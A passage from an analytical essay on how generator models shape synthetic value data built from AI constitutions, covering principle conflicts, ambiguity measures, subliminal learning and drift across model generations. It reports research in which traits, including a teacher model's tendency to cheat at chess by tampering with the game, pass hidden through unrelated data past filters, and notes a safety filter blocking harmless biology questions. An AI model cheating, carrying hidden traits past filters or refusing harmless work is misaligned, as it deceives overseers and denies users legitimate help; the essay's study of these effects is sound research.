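A principle drafted by the generator may only repeat the generator's own views. Suppose an author asks the generator for a principle about loyalty. It proposes that users should speak to a friend before reporting him, and the author finds this sensible and approves it. The generator then writes 10,000 answers that follow the principle. The principle would seem to have determined the data, even though most of the answers would have given the same advice without it.

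People still chose and approved the text. Askell led several rounds of revision, and the authors could reject anything they disliked. If they agree with a sentence, it expresses their view regardless of who drafted it. This is a good reply to the worry about authorship for principles they considered carefully, but the worry remains for passages they would have written differently from scratch.

People who review a draft are better at catching bad sentences than at noticing missing ones. The crowdworkers who checked model-written values for Sorensen and colleagues hardly ever noticed a missing consideration, while people asked about their own views often did. An author who edits a model's draft may likewise remove what seems wrong without thinking of what the model left out.

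Asking a model for feedback carries less risk than asking it for a draft. An author can ask what the model would do under a certain passage, and a surprising reply may expose an ambiguity. But the model may object most to passages that contradict its defaults, and softening them would move the text towards those defaults. Anthropic wants Claude to report disagreements and hopes Claude will recognise itself in the constitution, partly because Anthropic considers imposed values brittle. This aim is reasonable but conflicts somewhat with using a constitution to change a model's judgment.

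Who approves the principles also matters. LawAI points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the people they affect. Anthropic consulted outsiders, including legal scholars and Catholic clergy, but the company decided what to publish.

Approving the principles also doesn't mean approving everything a model generates from them. Human review helped Minder and colleagues choose a generator and improve its comments, but that generator then annotated 51.4 million documents, far more than anyone could read. Authors have much more control over the constitution. They could write their own position on each difficult question before asking a model for a draft, then compare the two. Any differences would show where the human text might change the data, and where an author who only approved the draft would have given up their own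 view.

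## What the generator decides when the human text is silent

Even principles written entirely by humans leave many decisions to the generator. A principle may not cover a case, may use a vague term, or may conflict with another principle when nobody has ranked the two. The generator still has to write something, and the student model learns from it.

### Silence, vagueness and conflict

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classroom policy that forbids students to use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it. If she asked an assistant whether she may do it, a generator writing the answer would have to guess the teacher's purpose. The answer would probably be yes if the teacher wanted to prevent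 cheating, and no if the teacher wanted students to study unaided.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 300,000 value trade-offs mentioned earlier, includes a case where models disagreed over a vague term. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. Other models then judged whether the answer complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, which calls for factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because it left out two well-established theories. "Accuracy" can mean that each statement is true or that the whole answer gives a true picture.

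Suppose a constitution contains two principles that can conflict, and doesn't rank them. One is that users may have their own material rewritten as they wish. The other is that the assistant should push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. A user asks the assistant to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, so that friends on social media will relate to it.

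The assistant could rewrite it, since the account belongs to the family, the original will still exist, and friends who would scroll past several solemn pages might read this version. Or the assistant could decline and suggest posting a passage from the original with a few personal words. A version full of emojis might make people laugh at something the user wants them to take seriously, and the user might regret it later. Each answer follows one of the principles, and a thoughtful person could defend either.

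The request comes from Zhang and colleagues' data. The two principles are simplified versions of Model Spec passages that the judging models cited. The OpenAI model declined to rewrite the account. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing the passage about pushing back, but Claude Sonnet 4 objected, citing the exception for material that users supply.

A generator may meet the same conflict in hundreds of conversations about love letters, eulogies and old diaries. If it usually declines, the student learns to rank the assistant's view of a user's interests above the user's ownership, even though no author wrote that ranking. The student may then apply it to a user who wants help with a blunt resignation letter. One more sentence in the constitution could have prevented this, such as an instruction to raise the concern once and then do as the user asks.

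### How often principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use "discretion" for the freedom people or models have in deciding which of two answers is better. To measure it, they took 21 principles from a project that drew up a constitution with members of the public. GPT-4o considered each principle separately and chose which of two answers followed it better, or neither. The pairs of answers came from two datasets of human preferences about safety, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF.

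In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted: at least two favoured different answers. In the rest, either no principle had a preference or all those that did agreed. These figures understate the room for judgment, because GPT-4o had to interpret every principle before voting on it, and the votes don't show how it read vague terms.

Writing more principles won't necessarily close the gaps. Buyl and colleagues point out that more principles cover more cases but are also likely to create more conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

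To find out how an annotator *a* (a person or a model) handles conflicts, they calculated how often it sides with principle *c* over principle *c′*:

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr\left(a \text{ prefers the answer that } c \text{ favours} \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ favour different answers}\right)$$

These probabilities give each annotator a ranking of the principles. The researchers then compared two annotators' rankings by calculating the share of principle pairs they put in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

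| Annotator | Difference from the human ranking, Anthropic data | Difference from the human ranking, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the human choices | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, before and after reinforcement learning | 39% and 44% | 42% and 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning | 69% and 71% | 51% and 52% |

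In the Anthropic data, the human choices gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three commercial models mostly ranked highest support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. All of these are respectable priorities, so a developer reading individual answers might not notice that a generator had changed their order.

The last two rows concern models that the researchers trained using the reward models in the first row. The reward models had learned much of the human ranking, but reinforcement learning brought neither language model closer to it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training changed what the models write, while the researchers tested them by asking them to choose between two answers. Llama 3 8B also chose against the principles about two-thirds of the time on the Anthropic data, even when none of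 the principles conflicted, so it was probably bad at choosing between answers.

### One text and several readers

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles the same and changed how they were applied. A model wrote the principles to explain human choices between pairs of answers in three datasets. Many of the principles concern style, such as preferring bullet points for clarity.

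The study reports two figures of about 73%, and they measure different things.

| What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, against a simple majority of the separate votes under each principle | 73.4% |
| Two different models, each voting under the same single principle | 72.2% |
| The same model voting under the same principle in repeated runs | 80.5% |

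The first row measures how much depends on combining the principles. A majority vote gives every applicable principle equal weight, while a model can decide that one matters more in a given case or bring in a consideration that isn't on the list. The other two rows measure how much depends on interpreting one principle, and they count only the pairs where both voters thought it applied. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement in any row.

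Two models disagree on about 28% of votes (second row), but two runs of one model disagree on about 20% (third row). So roughly 70% of the disagreement between models would appear without changing the model. The remaining 8 points are a better estimate of how differently the models interpret the text. This difference is modest, but it may matter more for training data than the 20%, because it won't average out.

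Dong and colleagues' measure of ambiguity separates the same two sources. They ask a group of readers whether a rule permits a case. If *x*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that reader *k* answers yes, and *x̄* is the average over all ℓ readers, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

where *s*² is the variance between readers. The sum measures how undecided individual readers are, and 4*s*² measures how much they differ from each other. Ten readers who each can't decide produce the maximum score of 1. So do ten readers who are all certain but split five to five.

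An undecided generator would write both answers about equally often, so the student would be trained on conflicting answers. If generators are certain but disagree with each other, each would write a consistent dataset, and the developer's choice of generator would determine the student's view. Nobody looking at only one of those datasets would see a problem.

A developer could use such a measure before generating any data, by having several models apply a draft principle to hard cases and then rewriting the principle where their answers differ. Asking a model how clear the principle is seems to work less well. Dong and colleagues wrote some rules that sound decisive but divide readers, and others that sound vague but that readers interpret alike. Their measure distinguished the two kinds when models played the readers, but a model's direct ratings did not. The evidence that simulated readers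 match real ones is more limited because it covers only one subject, university rules on speech.

Better wording may also help less than an author hopes. Clifford and colleagues had models rewrite weak principles using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the model judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, but agreement between different models rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%.

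### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in specifications on a much larger scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. They also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. Twelve models from four companies answered, and Claude Opus 4 helped score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

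Disagreement between models was a useful sign of problems in the Model Spec. The researchers had three models check whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the spec, and took the majority verdict. All five answers failed the check in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, compared with 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most. The researchers reason that if five quite different answers all break the spec, there may be no answer that satisfies it. In one such scenario, helping the user risked harm, but refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

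That 9.7% also depends on the judges. It rises to 49.4% if an answer counts as failing when any one of the three judges flags it. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of them, compared with about 36% for each of the others. But o3 was stricter on an answer with a worked example of how a bank might assess loans, which it flagged for having no disclaimer about financial advice.

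Answers could also differ a lot and still pass the compliance check. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused. Some only refused, while others also suggested legal ways to stay safe, and the judges found every answer compliant. A pipeline that filters only for compliance would keep both kinds, in whatever proportion the generator wrote them.

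The models' priorities differed mostly by company. Claude models tended towards ethical responsibility, Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok towards efficiency. So a generator probably doesn't fill gaps in the human text at random.

These results can't show how much of the variation comes from the text. The researchers built the scenarios to force conflicts, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary requests. The five OpenAI models share a specification but differ in size, age and training data. Some of the disagreement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came from a separate safety filter on Opus that blocked harmless biology questions.

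Prompting experiments avoid some of this, because the researcher can add the same text to each model's prompt and measure the change. In Yang and colleagues' medical dilemmas, the World Health Organization guidance changed the justice score by −0.26 to +0.34 on a two-point scale, depending on the model. Seven of the ten models gained at least 0.15, and two gained 0.03. A developer who tested the guidance on one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

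### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases, a person could in principle read the generated answer and object to it. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a generator can also pass a trait to a student through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues short lists of numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A student model that starts from the same base model then trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often picks the owl.

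The procedure is essentially context distillation with the useful content removed. Subliminal learning suggests that guidance can reach the student even when none of it is visible in the generator's output.

One explanation, argued in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction that slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. During training, the student can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects what it writes about animals. This would explain why teacher and student usually have to share a base model, since the same shift may have different effects in another model.

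The evidence mostly supports that condition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, the Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% after. Feng and colleagues did find transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

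### How fragile the effect is

Even with a shared base model, the effect depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% without that prompt. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, and none when they retrained all of a model's parameters instead of a low-rank adapter. They concluded that the effect was an unstable by-product of such adapters.

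Feng and colleagues dispute Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer was strongest at a middling adapter rank (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change each table of parameters). When Feng's team tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters retrained.

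Other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. Full retraining seems to need far more data before the trait appears. The effect of adding examples matters for value data because developers often generate more data while the human-written text stays the same. If the finding carries over, the extra data could strengthen a hidden influence from the generator.

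In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the Llama 3 students hardly changed, yet the researchers could roughly reconstruct the teacher's prompt from the training data. A developer might be able to use a similar method to check a dataset for influences that a reader can't see.

More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27% to 60% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95%. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as from the numbers it wrote,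 so ordinary training on text might have passed on less of the tendency.

A variant called phantom transfer looks more like a real pipeline. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes any answer that seems to reveal the preference. The preference can still pass to a student with a different base model. According to Feng and colleagues, later work traced this to subtle hints that people and models can often find by reading the answers. The problem here seems to be partly that the filter misses these hints.

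For most value data, visible content probably still has more influence than any hidden channel. If a generator writes 10,000 answers about loyalty, their content can pass on its view of loyalty. And if the student starts as an exact copy of the generator, it already has the generator's traits, apart from any that the prompt added. The risk of hidden transfer is greatest when a developer has trained the generator further than the student, and that training left a fault that isn't visible in the data. Filtering the text would then offer little protection, but using a generator with a different base model would probably help.

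### Whether a good reader should fill the gaps

One serious objection to treating all this as a defect is that every reader of a general text has to fill gaps, and a good reader does it well. Buyl and colleagues cite the judge Aharon Barak, who argued that the rule of law needs some discretion. Dong and colleagues add that open wording lets a law adapt to technologies its authors never imagined. An author who wanted no gaps would have to foresee every case, and the document would still need someone to apply it. On this view, a generator that reads a constitution sensibly is doing what the people who wrote it hoped for.

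The objection is right that gaps are unavoidable and often harmless. If every reasonable reader would let the student quiz herself, it hardly matters that the classroom policy doesn't mention quizzing. But the great-grandmother's story has more than one reasonable reading. Two generators could both read the constitution sensibly and still write conflicting answers, so the same text would produce different student models. Whoever wrote the constitution might have accepted either answer, but wouldn't have chosen between them.

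Courts also have ways of limiting discretion, which a data pipeline usually lacks. Judges give reasons, other courts can overrule them, and precedents build up slowly enough for people to object. A generator can apply a new reading to thousands of conversations before anyone has looked at one. Dong and colleagues describe work by He and colleagues that borrows two remedies from law and applies them to rules written for AI systems. The first is to revise a rule when a panel of model judges disagrees about it, and the second is to give whoever applies the rule instructions on how to interpret it.

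The claim that different readers produce different students is plausible, but most of the evidence behind it comes from models acting as judges.

| Evidence | Did the researchers train a student? |
|---|---|
| Agreement between models, or between a judge and a majority vote, under the same principles | No |
| Ambiguity scores for rules | No |
| Stress test of the Model Spec | No, they compared finished models that differ in many ways |
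| Medical constitutions | No, they changed only the prompt |
| Rankings of principles before and after reinforcement learning | Yes, but they tested the students as judges |
| Subliminal learning | Yes, but the traits did not come from a set of principles |

Clifford and colleagues argue that the instability they found also applies to constitutions used for training, but they didn't test this. The cheese experiment described earlier provides partial evidence, because students trained on documents that gave different reasons developed different values. If two generators interpret one constitution differently, their documents should differ too, though probably by much less than documents written from two deliberately opposed specifications. The closest direct test, the comparison of three generators in the animal-compassion project, was too limited to settle the question.

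A better test would give the same constitution and prompts to several generators, then train a copy of one student model on each generator's answers. The student's base model should be unrelated to the generators, to make subliminal transfer unlikely. Researchers would then question the students about cases where the generators had interpreted the constitution differently. If the students disagreed in the same way as their generators, the choice of generator would have decided questions that the constitution left open.

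## How much human input keeps the generator's judgment from dominating

Giving one constitution to several generators would show whether the choice of generator affects the student. A researcher would also have to vary the constitution to learn which matters more.

### A test for dominance

Take two human texts that call for opposite advice in the tax case, one in favour of speaking to the friend first and one in favour of reporting him. Two generators each write a dataset from each text, and the researcher trains a copy of the same student on each of the four datasets. Let *s*(*T*, *g*) be the share of test cases in which the student trained on text *T* and generator *g* advises reporting. The effects of the human text and of the generator are then

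$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|s(T_1,g)-s(T_2,g)\right| \qquad G = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{T}\left|s(T,g_1)-s(T,g_2)\right|$$

The generator dominates if *G* is larger than *H*. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Human text | Student of generator 1 advises reporting | Student of generator 2 advises reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verdicts in favour of patience | 20% | 60% |
| 5 verdicts in favour of reporting | 30% | 70% |
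| 100 verdicts in favour of patience | 10% | 20% |
| 100 verdicts in favour of reporting | 80% | 90% |

With five verdicts, changing the human text moves the student by 10 points, and changing the generator moves it by 40. With 100 verdicts, the figures are 70 and 10. The human text starts to have the larger effect somewhere between five and 100 verdicts, and that point is a reasonable definition of "enough" human input.

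A fair comparison of the human text's influence with the generator's has to allow for how much the texts and the generators differ to begin with. Two constitutions with nearly the same content would make any generator look dominant, because swapping them would change little. Suppose two people who disagree on every test case each supply five verdicts, and two generators' answers differ by 50 points without any anchor. If swapping the verdicts changes the answers by 10 points and swapping the generators changes them by 40, the answers reflect 10% of the difference between the people and 80% of the difference between the generators. The researcher should also score familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, since the human text could dominate on cases like the seeds and the generator on everything else.

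### Evidence from each half of the test

In their cheese experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the written reasons, while Clifford and colleagues changed only the model that applied a principle. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed both the human opinions and the generator, but in separate experiments.

For the first experiment, the researchers took American survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. A model reworded each training question 25 times. The researchers then trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures, ranging from none of one group's answers to all of them.

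The students exaggerated the mixture they were trained on. On questions that the training covered, the group with more than half of the examples got an even larger share of the students' answers. On other questions, the students shifted in the same direction but by less, and mostly when the mixture was between 30% and 70%.

If this exaggeration carries over to synthetic value data, a small share of human-written answers would influence the student model less than its size suggests. For example, a student trained on 20% human-written answers and 80% contrary answers from a generator would give the human answer less than 20% of the time. This is an inference, because people supplied both sets of answers in this experiment. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

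In the second experiment, the researchers changed the teacher. They had pairs of Llama models that leaned toward opposite groups answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: common-sense puzzles, academic multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. These students came to lean in the same directions as their teachers for every dataset, group and student model tested. Two of the three student models came from other model families (Qwen and OLMo), so the transfer did not require the shared base model that subliminal learning usually seems to require.

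Nothing counteracted the teachers' influence, because the students had no human text that conflicted with it. The full test would include such a text and compare their effects.

### Seeds as evidence for a view

A simple model can show what the number of seeds should depend on. Suppose the generator treats the seeds in its prompt as clues to the view of whoever wrote them. It starts with a default view *D*, which it considers more probable than the authors' view *A*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the odds after *n* seeds are given by

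$$\log\frac{P(A \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(D \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(D)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(s_i \mid A)}{P(s_i \mid D)}$$

The first term on the right is the generator's starting odds, or prior. Each term in the sum measures how much more likely someone with the authors' view is to write that seed than someone with the default view.

Nobody has established that language models work exactly like this. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) assumes that learning from a prompt is a form of Bayesian inference and cites several papers in support. Even as an approximation, the formula shows why the number of seeds alone means little.

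Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 for the default.

| How strongly each seed favours the authors' view | Seeds needed to reverse the odds | Seeds needed to reach 9 to 1 for the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 1.05 to 1 | 46 | 91 |
| 1 to 1 | Never | Never |

Seeds that hardly distinguish the two views are a bigger problem than a stronger default. If the odds started at 99 to 1, reversing them would take 12 seeds of the second kind, only twice as many as before.

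The variants of the tax case described earlier differ greatly in how much they can correct the generator's reasoning. Suppose the authors would wait to give the friend a chance to put things right, while the generator would wait because the sum is modest. A thousand verdicts about a brother instead of a friend would change nothing, since they fit both reasons equally well. One verdict in favour of waiting when the friend hid $900,000 could do more to correct the generator's reasoning than dozens of cases chosen without considering how it would likely interpret them. A sentence giving the authors' reason could do the same.

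The formula compares only two views. If the generator assigns a prior of zero to the authors' real view, no number of seeds will raise that view's probability. The generator will instead converge on the closest view with a nonzero prior.

The share of the data that expresses the authors' view also depends on how the generator chooses between views. After six seeds at 1.5 to 1, the authors' view has a probability of about 56%. A generator that chooses a view at random for each answer, in proportion to these probabilities, would express the authors' view in about 56% of the data. One that always chooses the more probable view would express it in all of the data after six seeds, but in none after five. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes a method for determining which pattern a model follows.

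### Seeds that repeat each other

Adding up the evidence from each seed is correct only if the seeds are independent given the view behind them, and they rarely are. An author who writes 46 cases in one afternoon may give them all the same tone, type of family and kind of wrongdoing, so a generator that can fit one case using an accidental feature can often fit the rest the same way.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If every pair of items has a correlation ρ, then *n* items carry about as much information as

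$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the 46 seeds count as 4.6, and no number of seeds can ever count as more than 5. Five seeds at 1.5 to 1 are not enough to reverse odds of 9 to 1, so the author could go on writing similar cases for years without changing the generator's view. Asking a second author, or deliberately choosing cases that differ, would lower the correlation and help much more.

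If the generator misreads one seed and writes 500 variants of it, they will probably all contain the same mistake. Nothing in the training data shows that they share one misreading, and the student learns from them much as it would from 500 separate judgments.

### The student's starting point

The student model also has a prior, and the amount of data needed to overcome it depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues prepared 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each one further on every mixture of answers.

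A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely erased a model's initial leaning. Whatever that leaning was, some mixture between 40% and 60% balanced the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, preserved much more of the initial leaning. A balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture balanced certain models.

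Even when training successfully changes a model's leaning, the change may be easy to undo. The researchers partly undid the last stage of training by scaling down its changes to the model's parameters. When that stage had reversed a two-stage model's original leaning, 48% to 59% of answers switched to the other group's. When both stages had favoured the same group, at most 1% did. A student trained to follow the human authors against its earlier leaning could therefore give the right answers on a test and still lose them easily in later training.

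### When models teach models

A developer can use each new model to write training data for the next, so a small loss in one round may grow over several. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses such a chain for languages, in which each learner studies examples produced by the previous one. The same mathematics applies to views about loyalty.

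Each learner sees some data *d*, adopts a view *h* with probability *P*(*h* | *d*), and produces new data from that view. If the learners' views already follow the prior, the next learner's will too:

$$\sum_{d}P(h \mid d)\sum_{h'}P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_{d}P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

Griffiths and Kalish showed that, under certain conditions, the chain also converges to the prior wherever it starts, so the influence of the first text eventually disappears.

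Suppose the prior gives the authors' view a probability of 10%, and the first model certainly holds that view. In each round, a new model learns from the previous one. If the previous model holds the authors' view, the new model has a 9% chance of losing it. If the previous model holds the default view, the new model has a 1% chance of adopting the authors' view. The chance that a model holds the authors' view is 41% after ten rounds and 21% after twenty, and it approaches 10% as the rounds continue. If larger datasets cut both transition probabilities to a tenth, the chance is still 91% after ten rounds, but it eventually approaches 10% too.

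The result requires all the learners to have the same prior, learn in the same way, and choose views at random in proportion to their probability. Later learners must also be able to move away from any view, and no fresh data may come in from outside. If learners always choose the most probable view instead, the prior still matters, but so do the amount and accuracy of the data they pass on. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) finds that making training sessions steadily longer can stop learners from falling back to the prior, though they still can't preserve the exact proportions of a mixture of views.

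Real pipelines don't meet several of these conditions. A new model usually has different pretraining data from the last one. If the developer has trained the new model on the constitution, the authors' view may also have become part of its default, in which case later rounds would lose much less of that view.

Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem to measure GPT-4's own expectations. For lifespans, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live, then drew a random age below that prediction for the next question. They ran 100 such chains of 12 steps for each of several quantities, and the chains settled after 1 to 11 steps. From then on, the answers should reflect GPT-4's expectations rather than the starting number. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the measurement avoids the complications of retraining.

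The same approach might reveal a generator's default judgment. A developer could give the generator a human verdict, ask it for the view behind that verdict, have it judge new cases from that view, and repeat until the original verdict no longer affected its judgments. Those final judgments would give a rough estimate of the prior odds that the seeds have to outweigh.

### What happens when models are retrained on their own output

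Two experiments in 2026 put something close to these chains into practice, and they appear to disagree.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 more, trained a fresh copy on those, and repeated the process for ten generations. One chain started from natural text and the other from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. By the tenth generation, a score for how systematically sentence structure matched meaning had fallen from 0.41 to 0.31 in the natural-text chain and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the artificial-text chain. The starting text then made almost no difference, at least by this measure, as the theorem predicts.

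The least common quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. This is a study of grammar, but the exceptions in an author's moral judgments are also rare, so they would probably be at similar risk of being lost.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied personality traits and beliefs, which are closer to values. They used model-written examples to give a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or a mystical tone they call "bliss". The model then answered ordinary requests for advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers.

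Results were erratic with small datasets. In one case, optimism grew stronger when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth round when they used 26. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds. Training on generated documents strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. The reliable exception was DPO in which each round continued from the last model and trained it to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. Traits then often kept growing, but restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented this.

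The two studies are easier to reconcile given how often each pattern appears in the data. A model with a mystical tone shows it in nearly every answer, so even 250 answers contain overwhelming evidence of it. An author's exception for siblings may appear in two answers out of 1,000, and the next model might easily fail to learn it. Twenty rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow drift, and Roe and colleagues could have missed a small one because they used only 12 test questions per trait, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

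Guo and colleagues also found that filtering could stop the decline. After ten generations, the score was 0.48 when a larger model kept the 70% of passages that did best on tests of comprehension and consistency, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% were kept. However, a filter for value data would need to judge values, and a model used as that filter has its own default judgments. The chain might then drift toward the filter's judgment instead of the generator's.

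### Keeping human text in every round

A developer can also keep human-written items in the training data. Roe and colleagues cite studies by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues in which mixing real data with synthetic data prevented models from degenerating. Gerstgrasser's team kept the original data in the training set and added each generation's output to it. But Guo and colleagues cite a later study by Dohmatob's team in which even a small fraction of synthetic data led to strong collapse. These studies all concern the general quality and variety of a model's output, and a model can write varied, fluent text while giving advice its developers would reject.

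A simple calculation shows how a human share might work for values. It is an illustration, and no experiment has measured its quantities. Let *a* be the share of human-written items in each round, all expressing the authors' view. The rest come from the previous model, and each round a fraction *d* of the authors' influence on them drifts back to the default. If *w* is the weight of the authors' view in the data, then

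$$w_{t+1} = a + (1-a)(1-d)\,w_t \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w_\infty = \frac{a}{a+(1-a)d}$$

The second expression has the same form as Griffiths and Kalish's result for two languages, where one language's long-run share is its rate of gain divided by the total rate of change.

| Human share in each round | Lasting weight if 2% drifts | Lasting weight if 10% drifts | Lasting weight if 50% drifts |
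|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 53% | 18% |
| 25% | 94% | 77% | 40% |

Without any human items, the authors' weight would fall to zero in every column. With 10% drift, it levels off at about a third if 5% of the data is human-written and at half if the share is about 9%. At the 5% share, the weight is still 75% after three rounds and 48% after ten, so a short experiment would make the human data look far more effective than it is in the long run.

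Human influence fades more slowly when a developer adds new synthetic data to the old instead of replacing it. Yasunaga and colleagues accumulated their training data this way, and after ten additions of 50,000 generated answers, their 5,000 original examples would make up only about 1% of it. If each model lost 10% of the human influence when it wrote new data, the accumulated set would still retain about 75% of that influence, compared with 38% if the developer kept a 1% human share but replaced the other data in every round. Most of the difference comes from keeping the early synthetic answers, which the model wrote before it had drifted much.

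Yasunaga and colleagues' model improved for ten rounds, while earlier methods had typically stopped improving after about three. They credit several choices, including using fresh prompts in every round and continuing to sample from the first fine-tuned models as well as the latest one. Sampling from the first models should also limit drift, because those models had learned only from the original examples. It is unknown whether the values in those examples would have lasted as well.

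### Why no single number follows

Drift differs between principles, even within a single constitution. If the authors want the model to be kind and the generator is already kind, almost none of their influence is lost and no human items may be needed. If they want the model to put keeping a sibling's secret above obeying the law, half of their influence on that principle might disappear in each round. In the illustration, a 5% human share would preserve 72% of the authors' influence on a principle with a drift of 2%, but only 10% on one with a drift of 50%. An average over the whole constitution would hide the loss on the second principle.

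The calculation also assumes that students learn views in proportion to the data, but Liu and colleagues' students exaggerated whichever view was in the majority. If that happened in every round, an authors' view with a weight of 34% could shrink much further, while one with 53% might grow. A few more human items could then decide the outcome if the two sides were nearly even, but would have almost no effect if one side were far ahead.

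A developer can still estimate how much human text a particular purpose needs by testing one principle at a time. Testing two opposed human texts with two generators and three amounts of text would require 12 datasets and 12 small student models. Training a second round of students on the first round's answers would give an early estimate of drift. The developer would have to repeat the test after changing the generator, because the new one might already agree with the human text on principles that had needed the most of it and disagree on others that had needed none.
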